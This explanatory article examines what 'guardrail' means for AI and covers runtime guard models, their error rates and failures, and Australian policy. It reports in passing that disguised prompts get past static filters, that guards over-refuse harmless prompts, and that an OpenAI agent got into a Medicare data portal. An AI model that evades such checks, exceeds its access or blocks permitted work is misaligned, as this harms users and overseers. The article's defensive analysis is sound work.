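# AI guardrails: how they are defined and what they are meant to protect people from

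## Three meanings of "guardrail"

In writing about artificial intelligence, a guardrail is anything people put in place to keep the making or use of AI from causing a stated harm. Engineers use the word for software that stops a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Politicians use it for laws, and companies for the limits they set on what customers may do with a product. Others mean arrangements that keep people able to understand, question and overrule AI systems. The word comes from roadside guardrails, which follow a stricter rule than most people who apply it to AI seem to have in mind.

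### The road barrier

Merriam-Webster dates the word "guardrail" to 1860 and defines it as a railing that guards against danger, especially one at the edge of a highway. *Guardrail Basics*, from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US agency for road policy, describes a barrier "intended to shield a motorist who has left the roadway". Because the barrier matters only once the driver has lost control and does nothing to improve anyone's driving, FHWA calls such devices "the last line of defense" in a brochure on roadside hardware.

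A steel guardrail can kill people who hit it at speed, so road engineers install one only where hitting it would do less harm than hitting what lies behind it, such as a ravine, a river, a row of trees or a bridge pier. Federal Lands Highway, the FHWA division that builds roads on federal land, sets out the procedure in its *Barrier Guide For Low Volume and Low Speed Roads*. The designer decides how wide a strip beside the road should be kept clear of obstacles, lists the hazards inside it, and considers both ways of correcting them and whether to install a barrier. The evaluation includes the barrier's price and the expected number of crashes into it, and only the most severe hazards qualify for a barrier.

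California's transport department has turned this comparison into a chart for embankments. The curve on the chart marks the combinations of height and slope at which going down the embankment is about as bad, on average, as hitting a guardrail (Caltrans, 2009). A guardrail reduces the overall severity of crashes at embankments that plot above the curve and increases it at those below.

Highway agencies also know roughly how well the devices work. FHWA reports that median barriers cut cross-median crashes on rural four-lane freeways by 97 percent. Deaths from crashes into guardrails fell 47 percent, from 568 in 1980 to 302 in 2017, while all US traffic deaths fell 27 percent. Hardware on the national network has to pass standardised crash tests to qualify for federal money, and FHWA trains state and local agencies to install and maintain it. But FHWA warns that no guardrail can protect every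 driver, because the vehicle's size, speed and angle all affect the result.

### From the roadside to politics, and then to AI

The political use is at least three decades old. Hennessey (2023), in *No Guardrails*, revisits a March 1993 *Wall Street Journal* editorial of the same name, in which Daniel Henninger complained that American life had lost its settled norms of conduct. Henninger's guardrails were self-control and self-restraint, so they protected people largely from their own lapses, much as steel guardrails do. The Atlantic's *The Seven Broken Guardrails of Democracy* (2016) applied the word to the rise of Donald Trump. In an essay for The New Republic, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt then defined the guardrails more precisely as two unwritten norms: politicians accept their rivals as legitimate, and they hold back from using their legal powers to the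 full. Their book *How Democracies Die* (2018) made the same argument.

By then the metaphor's meaning had reversed. A road guardrail protects the driver, while guardrails in Levitsky and Ziblatt's sense protect everyone else from the driver.

The list of things called guardrails has kept growing. Katz (2023), in *Revisiting America's Guardrails*, finds scholars applying the word to civic norms, election rules and courts. She adds independent officials such as inspectors general and election monitors, arguing that democratic decline almost always begins with a takeover of the civil service. Lozada (2026), in *Guardrails Won't Deter Trump. But You Might*, calls "guardrail" the most overused metaphor of Trump's second term. He argues that the word suggests some trustworthy person inspected the road long ago and put up sensible boundaries, and that it encourages everyone else to sit back and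 watch.

The word's first use in AI is harder to date, but it was in use by 21 October 2022. An online dictionary entry, *Definition of "guardrail"*, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose reporting on that date a worry that the release of open-source generative models "without guardrails" could provoke a backlash from regulators and the public and damage the whole industry. Engineers soon began using the word more narrowly. *AI Ethics by Design* (2024) describes "guardrail" as a recently popularised term for technology that filters a language model's inputs and outputs, and lists NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2023, among the first open-source products of the kind.

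The wider meanings remained in use. Merriam-Webster's example sentences from the press in September 2025 include ones about a car hitting a rail, a government health department losing its checks and balances, and an image generator whose maker had allegedly removed the blocks on copyright infringement. In February 2026, the examples in Merriam-Webster's *Definition of guardrail* concerned the Pentagon's demand that the AI company Anthropic drop two of its guardrails, or limits it had set on the use of its models.

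### What the published definitions constrain

An AI model is the trained program itself. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each step. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot from a software company is a deployer. Human oversight means that people monitor the system and can stop, correct or overrule it.

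Five published definitions of a guardrail show how far the usage has spread:

- In engineering, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) reserves "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape a system's actions as it executes them.
- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of highly autonomous AI, defines guardrails as mechanisms that verify an AI's outputs before those outputs can affect the real world.
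- For the consultancy McKinsey, they are systems that keep a company's AI tools in line with the company's own standards, policies and values.
- The governance paper *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes all the technical, procedural and ethical boundaries that hold AI behaviour within safe, lawful and intended limits.
- A Rutgers University glossary, in the entry AI & Human Rights Index's *Guardrails*, describes agreed limits and controls that combine policies, technical safeguards and human oversight.

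These papers disagree about what a guardrail constrains. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, a guardrail constrains a single action at the moment of execution. The paper expressly excludes governance documents and organisational processes from the term because it aims to work out which parts of a written standard can be enforced by software. *Superintelligent Agents* uses the term about as narrowly.

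McKinsey also uses "guardrail" to mean software, but judges that software by whether it does what the company running it wants. So its taxonomy includes "alignment guardrails", which can keep a chatbot's answers consistent with the brand even when an off-brand answer would harm no one outside the company.

*The SMART+ Framework* applies guardrails to the organisation around the model rather than to the model itself. They begin when people set a system's objectives and decide which outcomes are unacceptable, before there is any output to filter. The AI & Human Rights Index uses the term more broadly, extending it to the circumstances of the people a system affects. In its entry, guardrails help people understand and challenge automated decisions, and an institution whose guardrails fail must halt or change the system and provide remedies. Its editors describe the entry as an unfinished draft,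 so it is evidence that the broad usage exists, but not much more.

"Guardrail" therefore has three meanings. A **runtime check** is software that inspects a model's inputs, outputs or actions during use and blocks, changes or passes them. A **policy guardrail** is a legal or voluntary rule that restricts how AI is built, sold or used. Anthropic's limits on military customers are an example. A **protective framework** is a set of rules, work practices and design choices meant to preserve people's ability to judge and overrule AI systems.

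None of the five definitions directly describes a protective framework. The Rutgers entry comes closest, but it is mostly about the people a decision affects and has little on the staff who supervise the machine. Some papers also mix the senses within one list. *The Moral Check* (2026), a governance paper that draws on 130 studies, sorts guardrails into five "technical design mechanisms", including a firewall for hazardous prompts and a way for a person to contest a decision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) writes "mechanisms, policies, or constraints". Security engineers also disagree about the term. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) notes that terms in the field overlap, and calls the software that screens incoming prompts a "prompt guard", where other papers would count it as a guardrail.

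### Four questions and a medical chatbot

Calling something a guardrail explains little about it, so it helps to ask whom it protects, from what, by what means, and who keeps it working. These questions are easy to answer for a road barrier: it protects motorists from a drop or a tree by redirecting the car, and a highway agency tests and repairs it.

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot built on an outside developer's model. A patient on blood thinners asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The combination can cause serious bleeding, so an unqualified "yes" would be dangerous. The hospital could have guardrails in any of the three senses, and the chatbot's answer would differ with each.

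| | Runtime check | Policy guardrail | Protective framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | This patient, and the hospital from a lawsuit | Patients of every hospital under the rule | Patients, and the pharmacists who answer for the advice |
| From what? | A dangerous answer, or a leak of her records | A product on sale for purposes that nobody has tested | Mistakes that neither she nor the staff can recognise any longer |
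| By what means? | Software that blocks the draft answer or sends it to a pharmacist | For example, a ban on offering diagnoses, or a duty to test before release | Time for pharmacists to read transcripts, authority to switch the chatbot off, sources beside each answer, an easy way to reach a person |
| Who keeps it working? | Engineers at the developer or the hospital | A regulator, or the company that made the promise | Hospital managers, who have to keep paying for the time |

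Software guardrails are the easiest to illustrate from existing practice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes an agent with permission to open a customer database. A guardrail masks the personal details in a record before the agent passes it to a language model for summary. The same method would suit a patient's file. McKinsey describes a loop in which one component checks an answer and another corrects it, repeating until the answer passes or reaches a limit on attempts. It cites the bank ING, whose customer chatbot has filters for sensitive information and risky advice. McKinsey sells guardrail software itself and gives no failure rates for ING, so the example shows that companies use such filters but not how well they work.

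The columns of the table are less separate than they look. McKinsey's loop ends with a person reviewing the flagged and ambiguous cases, and the ibuprofen question could easily be one of them. The runtime check would then pass the decision to a pharmacist, and its value would depend on whether she has the time and knowledge to answer correctly.

The engineers' rule about barriers also applies to AI filters. A filter that refuses every question about medicines would stop the bad answer on ibuprofen, but it would also refuse to tell a patient who is already bleeding whether to call an ambulance. A hospital would therefore want to know whether a filter prevents more harm than it causes. Caltrans can look that up for an embankment, but a hospital mostly can't do the same for a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across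 the varied real-world uses of general-purpose AI, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

A chatbot can also harm patients in a subtler way, through what it infers about them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for chatbots that behave in humanlike ways, proposes that the system respond differently to people in vulnerable situations, with guardrails to protect them from the side effects of this process. The chatbot should infer only what the reply requires. For example, it can recognise that agreeing with a persecutory belief would be unsafe without establishing that the user has psychosis. Nor should it store the assessment, which would then follow the person into later conversations as a label. The paper is a proposal and includes an agenda for evaluation.

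Upkeep gets the least attention. None of the five definitions above names anyone responsible for it, although the surrounding text sometimes says more. *The SMART+ Framework*, for example, calls for tests under normal and stressed conditions, including deliberate attacks, with written reports of the results. The hospital needs upkeep because drug guidance changes and the developer updates the model, so a filter that worked in January may be checking for the wrong things by June.

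### Whether to drop the word

In 2026, staff at dxw, a British digital agency, argued over whether to stop using the term "guardrail" with clients, and published both sides in *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?*. The case for dropping the term is that AI guardrails are less predictable than physical ones. When a physical rail fails, anyone can usually see where it gave way. An AI guardrail may be only an instruction in the prompt, or a second AI that checks the first. Nobody knows how likely it is to fail, yet the word leaves clients feeling that the bad outcome cannot happen. On this view, the agency should instead talk about threats, appetite for risk and the cost of controls, as security staff already do for other software.

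The defenders answered that physical rails fail too. People climb over them, and motorway barriers corrode in ways that the public does not always hear about. Rails improved over time and the AI versions will as well. Besides, the word is already everywhere, including the dictionary, and a campaign against it would waste effort. (The dictionary point is half right. Merriam-Webster still defines only the railing, though its example sentences are full of the figurative use.)

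McKinsey contradicts the critics on predictability, holding that most guardrails are fully deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The two sides disagree partly because the dxw critics count instructions in a prompt as guardrails, while McKinsey is mainly describing separate checking software. But a deterministic filter can still fail, for example by always catching the word "overdose" and always missing a misspelling of it. *The Moral Check* cites several studies in which disguised or slightly altered prompts systematically got past static filters.

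The better argument against the word "guardrail" is probably that it can suggest more evidence than there is. Both sides at dxw accept that barriers fail, but highway agencies can say how often, for which vehicles and after which tests. A client who hears "guardrail" may assume that somebody has done the equivalent work for the chatbot. Calling the safeguards "controls", an alternative that dxw mentions, would not supply the missing numbers. The privacy professionals' association IAPP makes a related point in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* about companies that rely on guardrails as their main safety mechanism. It argues that the software catches predefined categories of bad content but does not evaluate legal risk, so asking only whether a company has guardrails is not enough. The people at dxw left the choice of word open, but agreed that clients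 should hear plainly what the risks are and that no control is impenetrable.

Lozada's objection about spectators, which did not come up at dxw, applies most strongly to protective frameworks. These frameworks are meant to keep people alert and able to intervene, but the guardrail metaphor suggests that someone else has already dealt with the danger. A pharmacist who hears that the hospital's chatbot "has guardrails" may well conclude that she can read fewer transcripts.

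## Checks on what a model takes in and puts out

Because a runtime check is separate from the model, a hospital can add one to a chatbot it did not build, update the check without retraining the model, and use the same filter for several products. The IAPP article on guardrails, whose three contributors work for Luminos.AI, gives these as the reasons engineers like such filters. The drawback, according to the article, is that the filter has to run every time anyone uses the system, so engineers tend to pick fast, cheap methods, such as searching for particular words.

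### The check as a function

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) formally define a guardrail in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. A model *M* receives a prompt *x* and produces an output *y*. A guard *G* takes that output and returns *y′* = *G*(*y*), which is what the user sees. The guard may return *y* unchanged, return nothing, or return an altered version, for example with a patient's name removed. Guards on prompts and actions work the same way, but take the prompt or action as input.

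Many guards use a classifier to score how risky a text looks, and block the text if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Other guards give the text and a set of written rules to a second language model and act on its verdict.

A guard can make two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of harmful content it passes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless content it blocks. Kuamr and colleagues add two other drawbacks: the delay the check causes, and any loss of usefulness in replies that get through in altered form.

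### One request from start to finish

Suppose the patient on blood thinners asks the hospital's chatbot about ibuprofen, and the hospital has installed a check wherever it can.

Her message first goes through an input check. A classifier gives it a low risk score, so it goes on to the model. If the score had been above the threshold, she would have received a refusal and the model would never have processed her question.

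Many recent models write a reasoning trace, which is their working text, before they answer. A trace can contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal, and users can read those instructions if the product displays traces. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, traces and final answers, using 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Fourteen of the 18 did best on prompts and worst on traces. One of them, WildGuard, had an F1 score of 86 percent on prompts and 60 percent on traces. F1 falls both when a guard misses harmful text and when it flags harmless text. Most of the labels treated as correct came from a majority vote of three other language models, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models.

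An output check then examines the draft reply. If the draft wrongly tells her that ibuprofen is fine, the check has to recognise a medical error in a friendly, fluent sentence. A filter for abusive language or banned words will miss it. A better check might hold the draft back and send it to a pharmacist, who would want to know which words were flagged. Current guard models are poor at identifying those words. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to quote the evidence for their verdicts, the best model's overlap with the annotated evidence was below 15 percent.

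Finally, the patient asks the chatbot to move Thursday's blood test, and the model sends a command to the booking system. A check on tool use intercepts the command before it takes effect. It can look up whether the chatbot has permission to move appointments and whether this appointment belongs to this patient. The hospital's database has definite answers to both questions, so this check is much easier to get right than the one on the ibuprofen advice.

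### Replacing an action instead of refusing it

Blocking works only if doing nothing is safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a car that is speeding toward an obstacle. They propose a *safety filter*, borrowed from control theory, the mathematics used to keep machines such as aircraft and robots within safe limits. The filter has a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The monitor estimates whether the system could still stay safe after a proposed action. The intervention rule allows the action if it could, and otherwise replaces it with the action the fallback policy recommends.

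The monitor judges outcomes in the world, not the wording of the model's output. For a car, let ℓ be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, with negative values once the car has hit something or left the road. The safety value *V* of a situation is the smallest ℓ that the car will ever reach if it does everything possible to avoid failure from now on:

*V* = max over all driving policies of (min over all future times of ℓ)

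If the safety value *V* is negative, the car will crash whatever it does. For example, a car that needs 15 metres to turn away from a wall but is only 10 metres from it has a negative *V*, even though its distance from the wall is still positive. A monitor that checks only one step ahead would keep approving the car's actions until it was too late to turn.

Nobody can compute *V* exactly for a system that receives information about the world as text, so Pandya and colleagues estimated it. They trained a small language model by trial and error in a simulator that provided the real outcomes of its actions, then used the estimates for the monitor and for choosing the fallback action. In simulated driving, this guardrail reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs when it did all the steering, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. A version with full access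 to the simulator's internal state reached 85 percent, which is roughly the upper limit.

The researchers also trained an equivalent of Llama Guard, a widely used model that can only flag and block, to supervise other models driving simulated cars. It had the lowest failure rate of any guardrail, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it flagged something. The cars reached their goal no more often than they did without it. Adding a fallback policy barely helped, because the warnings came too late for the cars to recover.

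The other tests are weaker evidence. In a shopping task, the guardrail had to bring a cart under 50 dollars by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight carts, but so did GPT-4o with no special training. In another test, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated human driver, and safe arrivals rose from 45 to 64 percent. The researchers had given it the correct manoeuvre, so this result mostly shows that it could phrase advice persuasively.

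Even in the main driving test, the monitor approved 44 percent of the actions after which its own fallback policy could not keep the car safe. The method also needs a simulator with trustworthy outcomes and a fixed definition of failure. Hospitals have no such simulator for their patients, but they could still use a fallback. The ibuprofen question could trigger a message that pharmacists wrote beforehand, instead of a bare refusal. The message would ask the patient to wait for a pharmacist's advice and list the signs of bleeding that need an ambulance.

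### When a perfect check is impossible

Better engineering reduces a guard's errors, but Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some rules it can't remove them all, at least for an idealised model that can produce any text.

In their setting, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted output, and *exact* if it does both. Either soundness or permissiveness is easy to achieve alone, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

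The theorem applies to a model that can output any finite string of characters. An exact guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is *decidable*. A policy is decidable if there is an algorithm that, given any string, always finishes and correctly determines whether the string is forbidden. A list of banned phrases is decidable because a program can search the text for them.

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop running. Suppose an algorithm could always predict this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists. Alan Turing proved this in the 1930s.

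Some natural safety rules are also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can apply them correctly in every case. One example is a rule that forbids every program that would delete a patient's file and permits every other program. Someone could write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the file only if the calculation ends. To classify that program, a guard has to determine whether the calculation ends, and no algorithm can do that for all calculations. A rule that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and permits every true one is undecidable too, as a consequence of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

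One half of the proof is immediate. If a policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the exact guard. For the other half, suppose that somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden:

1. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until it emits *w*. The search must succeed eventually, because the model can emit every string.
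2. Give the guard *w* together with the prompt that produced it.
3. The guard is exact, so its verdict is correct.

These steps decide the policy for any *w*. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.

Any guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and have an algorithm that decides the policy. If the guard is sound, all of its mistakes are permitted outputs that it blocks. These limits also apply to a language model used as a guard, because a language model is also a program.

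The theorem counts the strings a guard gets wrong, not how often it goes wrong in use, so the infinitely many errors could all fall on text that nobody ever generates. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, and any error rate above zero, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. One such guard passes the permitted outputs in a finite collection that covers nearly everything the model will produce, and blocks everything else. But for an undecidable policy, no single procedure can build these guards for every such collection.

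Real models also stop at some maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, if only as a huge table with a verdict for each output. The theorem does not determine whether a guard of practical size exists for a particular product.

Some rules about actions can be enforced exactly. Suppose the rule is "never send the delete command", and a monitor inspects every command before it takes effect. The monitor doesn't have to predict anything, because it can stop the program when the next command is "delete". This approach requires a complete list of harmful commands and a monitor that nothing can get past. It also fails when the command is ordinary but the content is harmful, as when a program writes a dangerous document to a file. The hospital could use such a monitor for its booking system, but not for advice about ibuprofen.

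The report is a preprint, labelled version 0.1, so details may change. The central proof is a few lines long, and a reader who knows some computability theory can check it. Amer and colleagues say the mathematics follows from much older results by Turing, Gödel and the logician Henry Rice. They advise against promising that a system will "never" produce outputs of a kind defined by meaning or effect. Instead, they say, a buyer or regulator should ask for a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

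That specification has to include the adversary, because a low average error rate is a poor measure of how well the check stops people who reword and disguise their requests until one succeeds. If a fraction α of uses come from such people, they succeed with probability σ, and each success causes at least λ of damage, the expected damage per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the check works on everyone else.

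### Ten missed messages and 9,990 false alarms

When forbidden messages are rare, even a guard with a low error rate can block more permitted messages than forbidden ones. In an invented example, a chatbot handles one million messages, of which 1,000 are forbidden. Its guard catches 99 percent of the forbidden messages and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the permitted ones, so it blocks 990 forbidden messages and 9,990 permitted ones.

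| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The guard misses 10 of the 1,000 forbidden messages. Only 990 of the 10,980 messages it blocks are forbidden, so a staff member reviewing them would find a false alarm about ten times out of eleven. To reduce false alarms to half of the blocked messages, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

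The result depends heavily on how common forbidden messages are. If they made up a tenth of the traffic, the same guard would block 99,000 forbidden messages and 9,000 permitted ones, and about 92 percent of its alarms would be correct. Researchers usually test guards on collections with a large share of harmful prompts, so a guard that looks precise in a published test can raise mostly false alarms in a hospital.

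### What the checks cost in practice

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the effect of checks on a complete system. They put Jev, a decision model that returns the probability that a text is harmful, around a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 970 test prompts included 720 that their original compilers had labelled harmful. The other 250 were harmless and came from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too much.

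The study compared three arrangements. In the first, the model worked alone. In the second, Jev blocked every prompt with a harm score of 0.5 or more. In the third, Jev blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it let the model answer and then checked the answer.

| | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
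| Input check | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiers with output check | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The simple input check stopped nearly all the harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless ones rose ninefold. The tiered system answered most of the harmless prompts that the simple check had blocked, but let through more than twice as many harmful ones. For example, the simple check blocked "What is suicide?" because the question looked risky, while the tiered system let the model answer and found the answer harmless. Both systems handled a question about choking an opponent in judo wrongly.

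The output check contributed little. It blocked 13 answers, but one of the researchers read them and found that six were safe. After the team retuned the thresholds, the tiers did slightly better than a retuned input check, but the advantage was not consistent on prompts held back from the tuning.

About 97 percent of the prompts that the simple input check blocked were labelled harmful. This is far higher than the 9 percent in the example above because nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful and the check's error rates stayed the same, only about 1 percent of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. The figure for ordinary traffic is probably higher, because the harmless prompts in XSTest were designed to resemble harmful ones. "Answered" means only that the model did not refuse. In a sample of 40 of the unguarded model's answers to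 harmful prompts, six were safe.

Kumar and colleagues compared commercial services, small classifiers and general language models as guards, using five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly harmless prompts. The clearest trade-off came from asking a language model to reason step by step before classifying a prompt. With Mistral Large as the guard, this raised the F1 score on one set of harmful requests from 0.961 to 0.979. But it lowered the score on harmless prompts that sound harmful from 0.951 to 0.825, and increased the delay from about 1.3 seconds to almost 9. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on those harmless prompts and 0.010 on the harmful requests, most likely because it let almost everything in both sets through.

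Kumar and colleagues conclude from such results that there is "no free lunch", meaning that letting less harmful content through always brings less usefulness, more false alarms or more delay. Their tables don't support a claim that strong. One commercial service beat another on all ten sets of prompts and was about seven times faster, so a customer who switched to it would give up nothing on any of these measures. The trade-off is real for a single guard with an adjustable threshold, and perhaps for the best guards available at a given time. The better service belongs to Enkrypt AI, where all five researchers work, so its scores need independent confirmation.

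For systems that act in the physical world, it also matters where the check is placed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares checks on what an agent perceives with checks on what it plans to do. In tests on safe tasks with an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama Guard raised false alarms 2.7 percent of the time when checking perception and 18.4 percent when checking plans. The agent completed 62 percent of these tasks with no guard, 59 percent with Llama Guard checking perception, and 45 percent with a different guard, EMBGuard, checking its plans. Giving EMBGuard the view from the agent's camera raised the last figure to 51 percent, but the same kind of change also let more attacks through. Checking actions is therefore not necessarily more reliable than checking text. The hospital's booking check is easy because its rules are definite, but a guard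 on a robot's plan has to interpret what the plan means.

### Controls that come before a filter

*AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, a white paper the University of York introduced in 2024, argues that the guardrail metaphor misleads people by making risk control look too simple. A single barrier suggests a single known hazard, such as the drop at the edge of a road, but general-purpose AI has many uses and can go wrong in many ways. A project team that asks only which filter to install skips several decisions, including which hazard the filter is for and whether a barrier is the right response. The white paper turns to safety engineering for more specific methods.

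It also warns against guarding a model with the same model. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong drug advice in one reply out of a hundred, and an independent checker misses one error in ten. Only one reply in a thousand would then be wrong and still reach the user. But if the checker is another copy of the chatbot, it has the same gaps in its medical knowledge and may approve nearly every mistake, so the rate could stay close to one in a hundred. A steel guardrail doesn't have this problem, because whatever made the driver swerve doesn't affect the steel. Using a different model reduces the overlap, although two models trained on similar text may still share errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a different type of guard, a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but has no goals of its own.

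The white paper's alternative to a lone barrier is a five-level hierarchy of controls. Factories have long used such rankings, which put measures that remove a hazard above measures that depend on people behaving carefully. In the usual workplace version, the levels would apply to the hospital's chatbot roughly as follows:

1. *Elimination*: the hospital leaves drug advice out of the chatbot altogether.
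2. *Substitution*: the chatbot retrieves answers that pharmacists have written and does not compose its own.
3. *Engineering controls*: software blocks a risky draft or sends it to a pharmacist.
4. *Administrative controls*: the hospital trains its staff and requires them to review a sample of transcripts.
5. *Personal protective equipment*: the patient gets the means to protect herself, such as a warning and the pharmacy's phone number.

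A runtime check belongs on the third level, after two stronger options, much as a road engineer considers removing a tree before putting a rail in front of it. The stronger options also have drawbacks, as does a filter that refuses every question about medicines. Amer and colleagues argue that a restriction can itself create danger by withholding a warning or a remedy, and that nobody should count blocked outputs as harmless just because they are blocked.

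### Whom the checks protect

Runtime checks mostly protect the people who receive a model's output and third parties whom it could harm. A filter on dangerous instructions protects the potential victims of the person asking, and a safety filter on a car protects the passengers and other people on the road.

These checks are weakest when no single output looks wrong. The IAPP article lists discrimination among the harms that can get past a filter without a banned word. If the hospital's chatbot recommended a doctor's appointment slightly more often to men than to women with the same symptoms, each reply might still be polite and medically defensible. A check that examines one reply at a time would pass them all. Someone would have to think to look for the pattern, then compare thousands of conversations to find it.

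## Rules that governments and companies call guardrails

A law can require a hospital to check whether its chatbot sends men to the doctor more often than women, a pattern that a filter checking one reply at a time can't detect. This kind of rule is a policy guardrail. It works only if people carry it out, so a useful one specifies who must do what, and who steps in if they don't.

Policy guardrails differ from principles and standards, though the three are easy to confuse. A principle states a value, such as fairness, but gives nobody a duty. A standard describes a way of doing something. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, binds no one by itself. However, a law can accept compliance with a standard as evidence that a company has met a broader duty, as the EU's AI Act does. The simplest policy guardrail is a prohibition, which forbids a specific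 use. Most others allow a use on conditions. For example, a hospital might be allowed to run a chatbot only if it tests the system and keeps records.

### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government published two lists of ten guardrails that were almost the same. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) gave advice that any organisation could follow. The same department's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) proposed legal duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Under the proposal, organisations would have to:

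1. publish an accountability process;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of data;
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. enable human control or intervention;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI generated what they see;
7. let people challenge outcomes;
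8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can inspect;
10. certify that they comply.

The voluntary list replaced the tenth item, certification, with a request to consult the people a system affects. Certification would have required a check of the other nine items before a product went on sale, although the government left open whether developers could do the check themselves.

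The fifth item required that people can understand a high-risk system, oversee it and intervene where necessary. The department accepted that a person can't always take part in real time, and that involving one may make a system less reliable. In those cases the developer should design the system so that a person can review its work and reverse a decision. Whoever oversees the system in use must be able to see and interpret information about its outputs, and know enough about the model's limits to judge whether those outputs are accurate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar requirement.

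For the hospital's chatbot, this would mean having pharmacists who can read the transcripts, know what the model tends to get wrong and can undo a change to an appointment. Under the first item, the hospital would also have to give details of the training it offers them. But the proposal didn't set a minimum time per transcript or include a test of whether pharmacists can still spot errors after a year of reading mostly correct answers.

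The proposal would protect people affected by high-risk AI from known or foreseeable harms by placing duties on developers and deployers. The government had not decided who would enforce the rules. It offered three options: write the guardrails into existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law that existing regulators would enforce, or pass an AI Act with its own enforcement.

It chose none of them, and in October 2025 the department published simpler voluntary guidance with six practices, which still included human oversight, according to The Qldr's *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan*. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, made existing law the foundation for dealing with AI risks in place of the mandatory guardrails, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. The law scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a major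 reversal in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*. Others, including Johnson (2025) in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, described it as a pause.

The Australian government proposed mandatory rules again in 2026, but for different organisations. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national standard that would be "clear, consistent, and mandatory", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. In late September, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had got into an old data portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer, in June. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

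On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for companies that build "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety frameworks and adapting to updated rules. A new regulator would enforce them with penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 but has not decided which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would start. A parliamentary committee added 46 recommendations in its final report, including one to give evaluators employee-like access to AI laboratories. Those recommendations do not change the law, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's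 AI Inquiry* (2026).

None of the six duties repeats the fifth guardrail, and none would apply to a hospital that only uses a chatbot. The only binding duty that starts soon comes from privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that this duty applies even when a person reviews the output. The patient would learn that software was involved, but the rule does not help the reviewer catch a mistake.

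### Anthropic and the Pentagon

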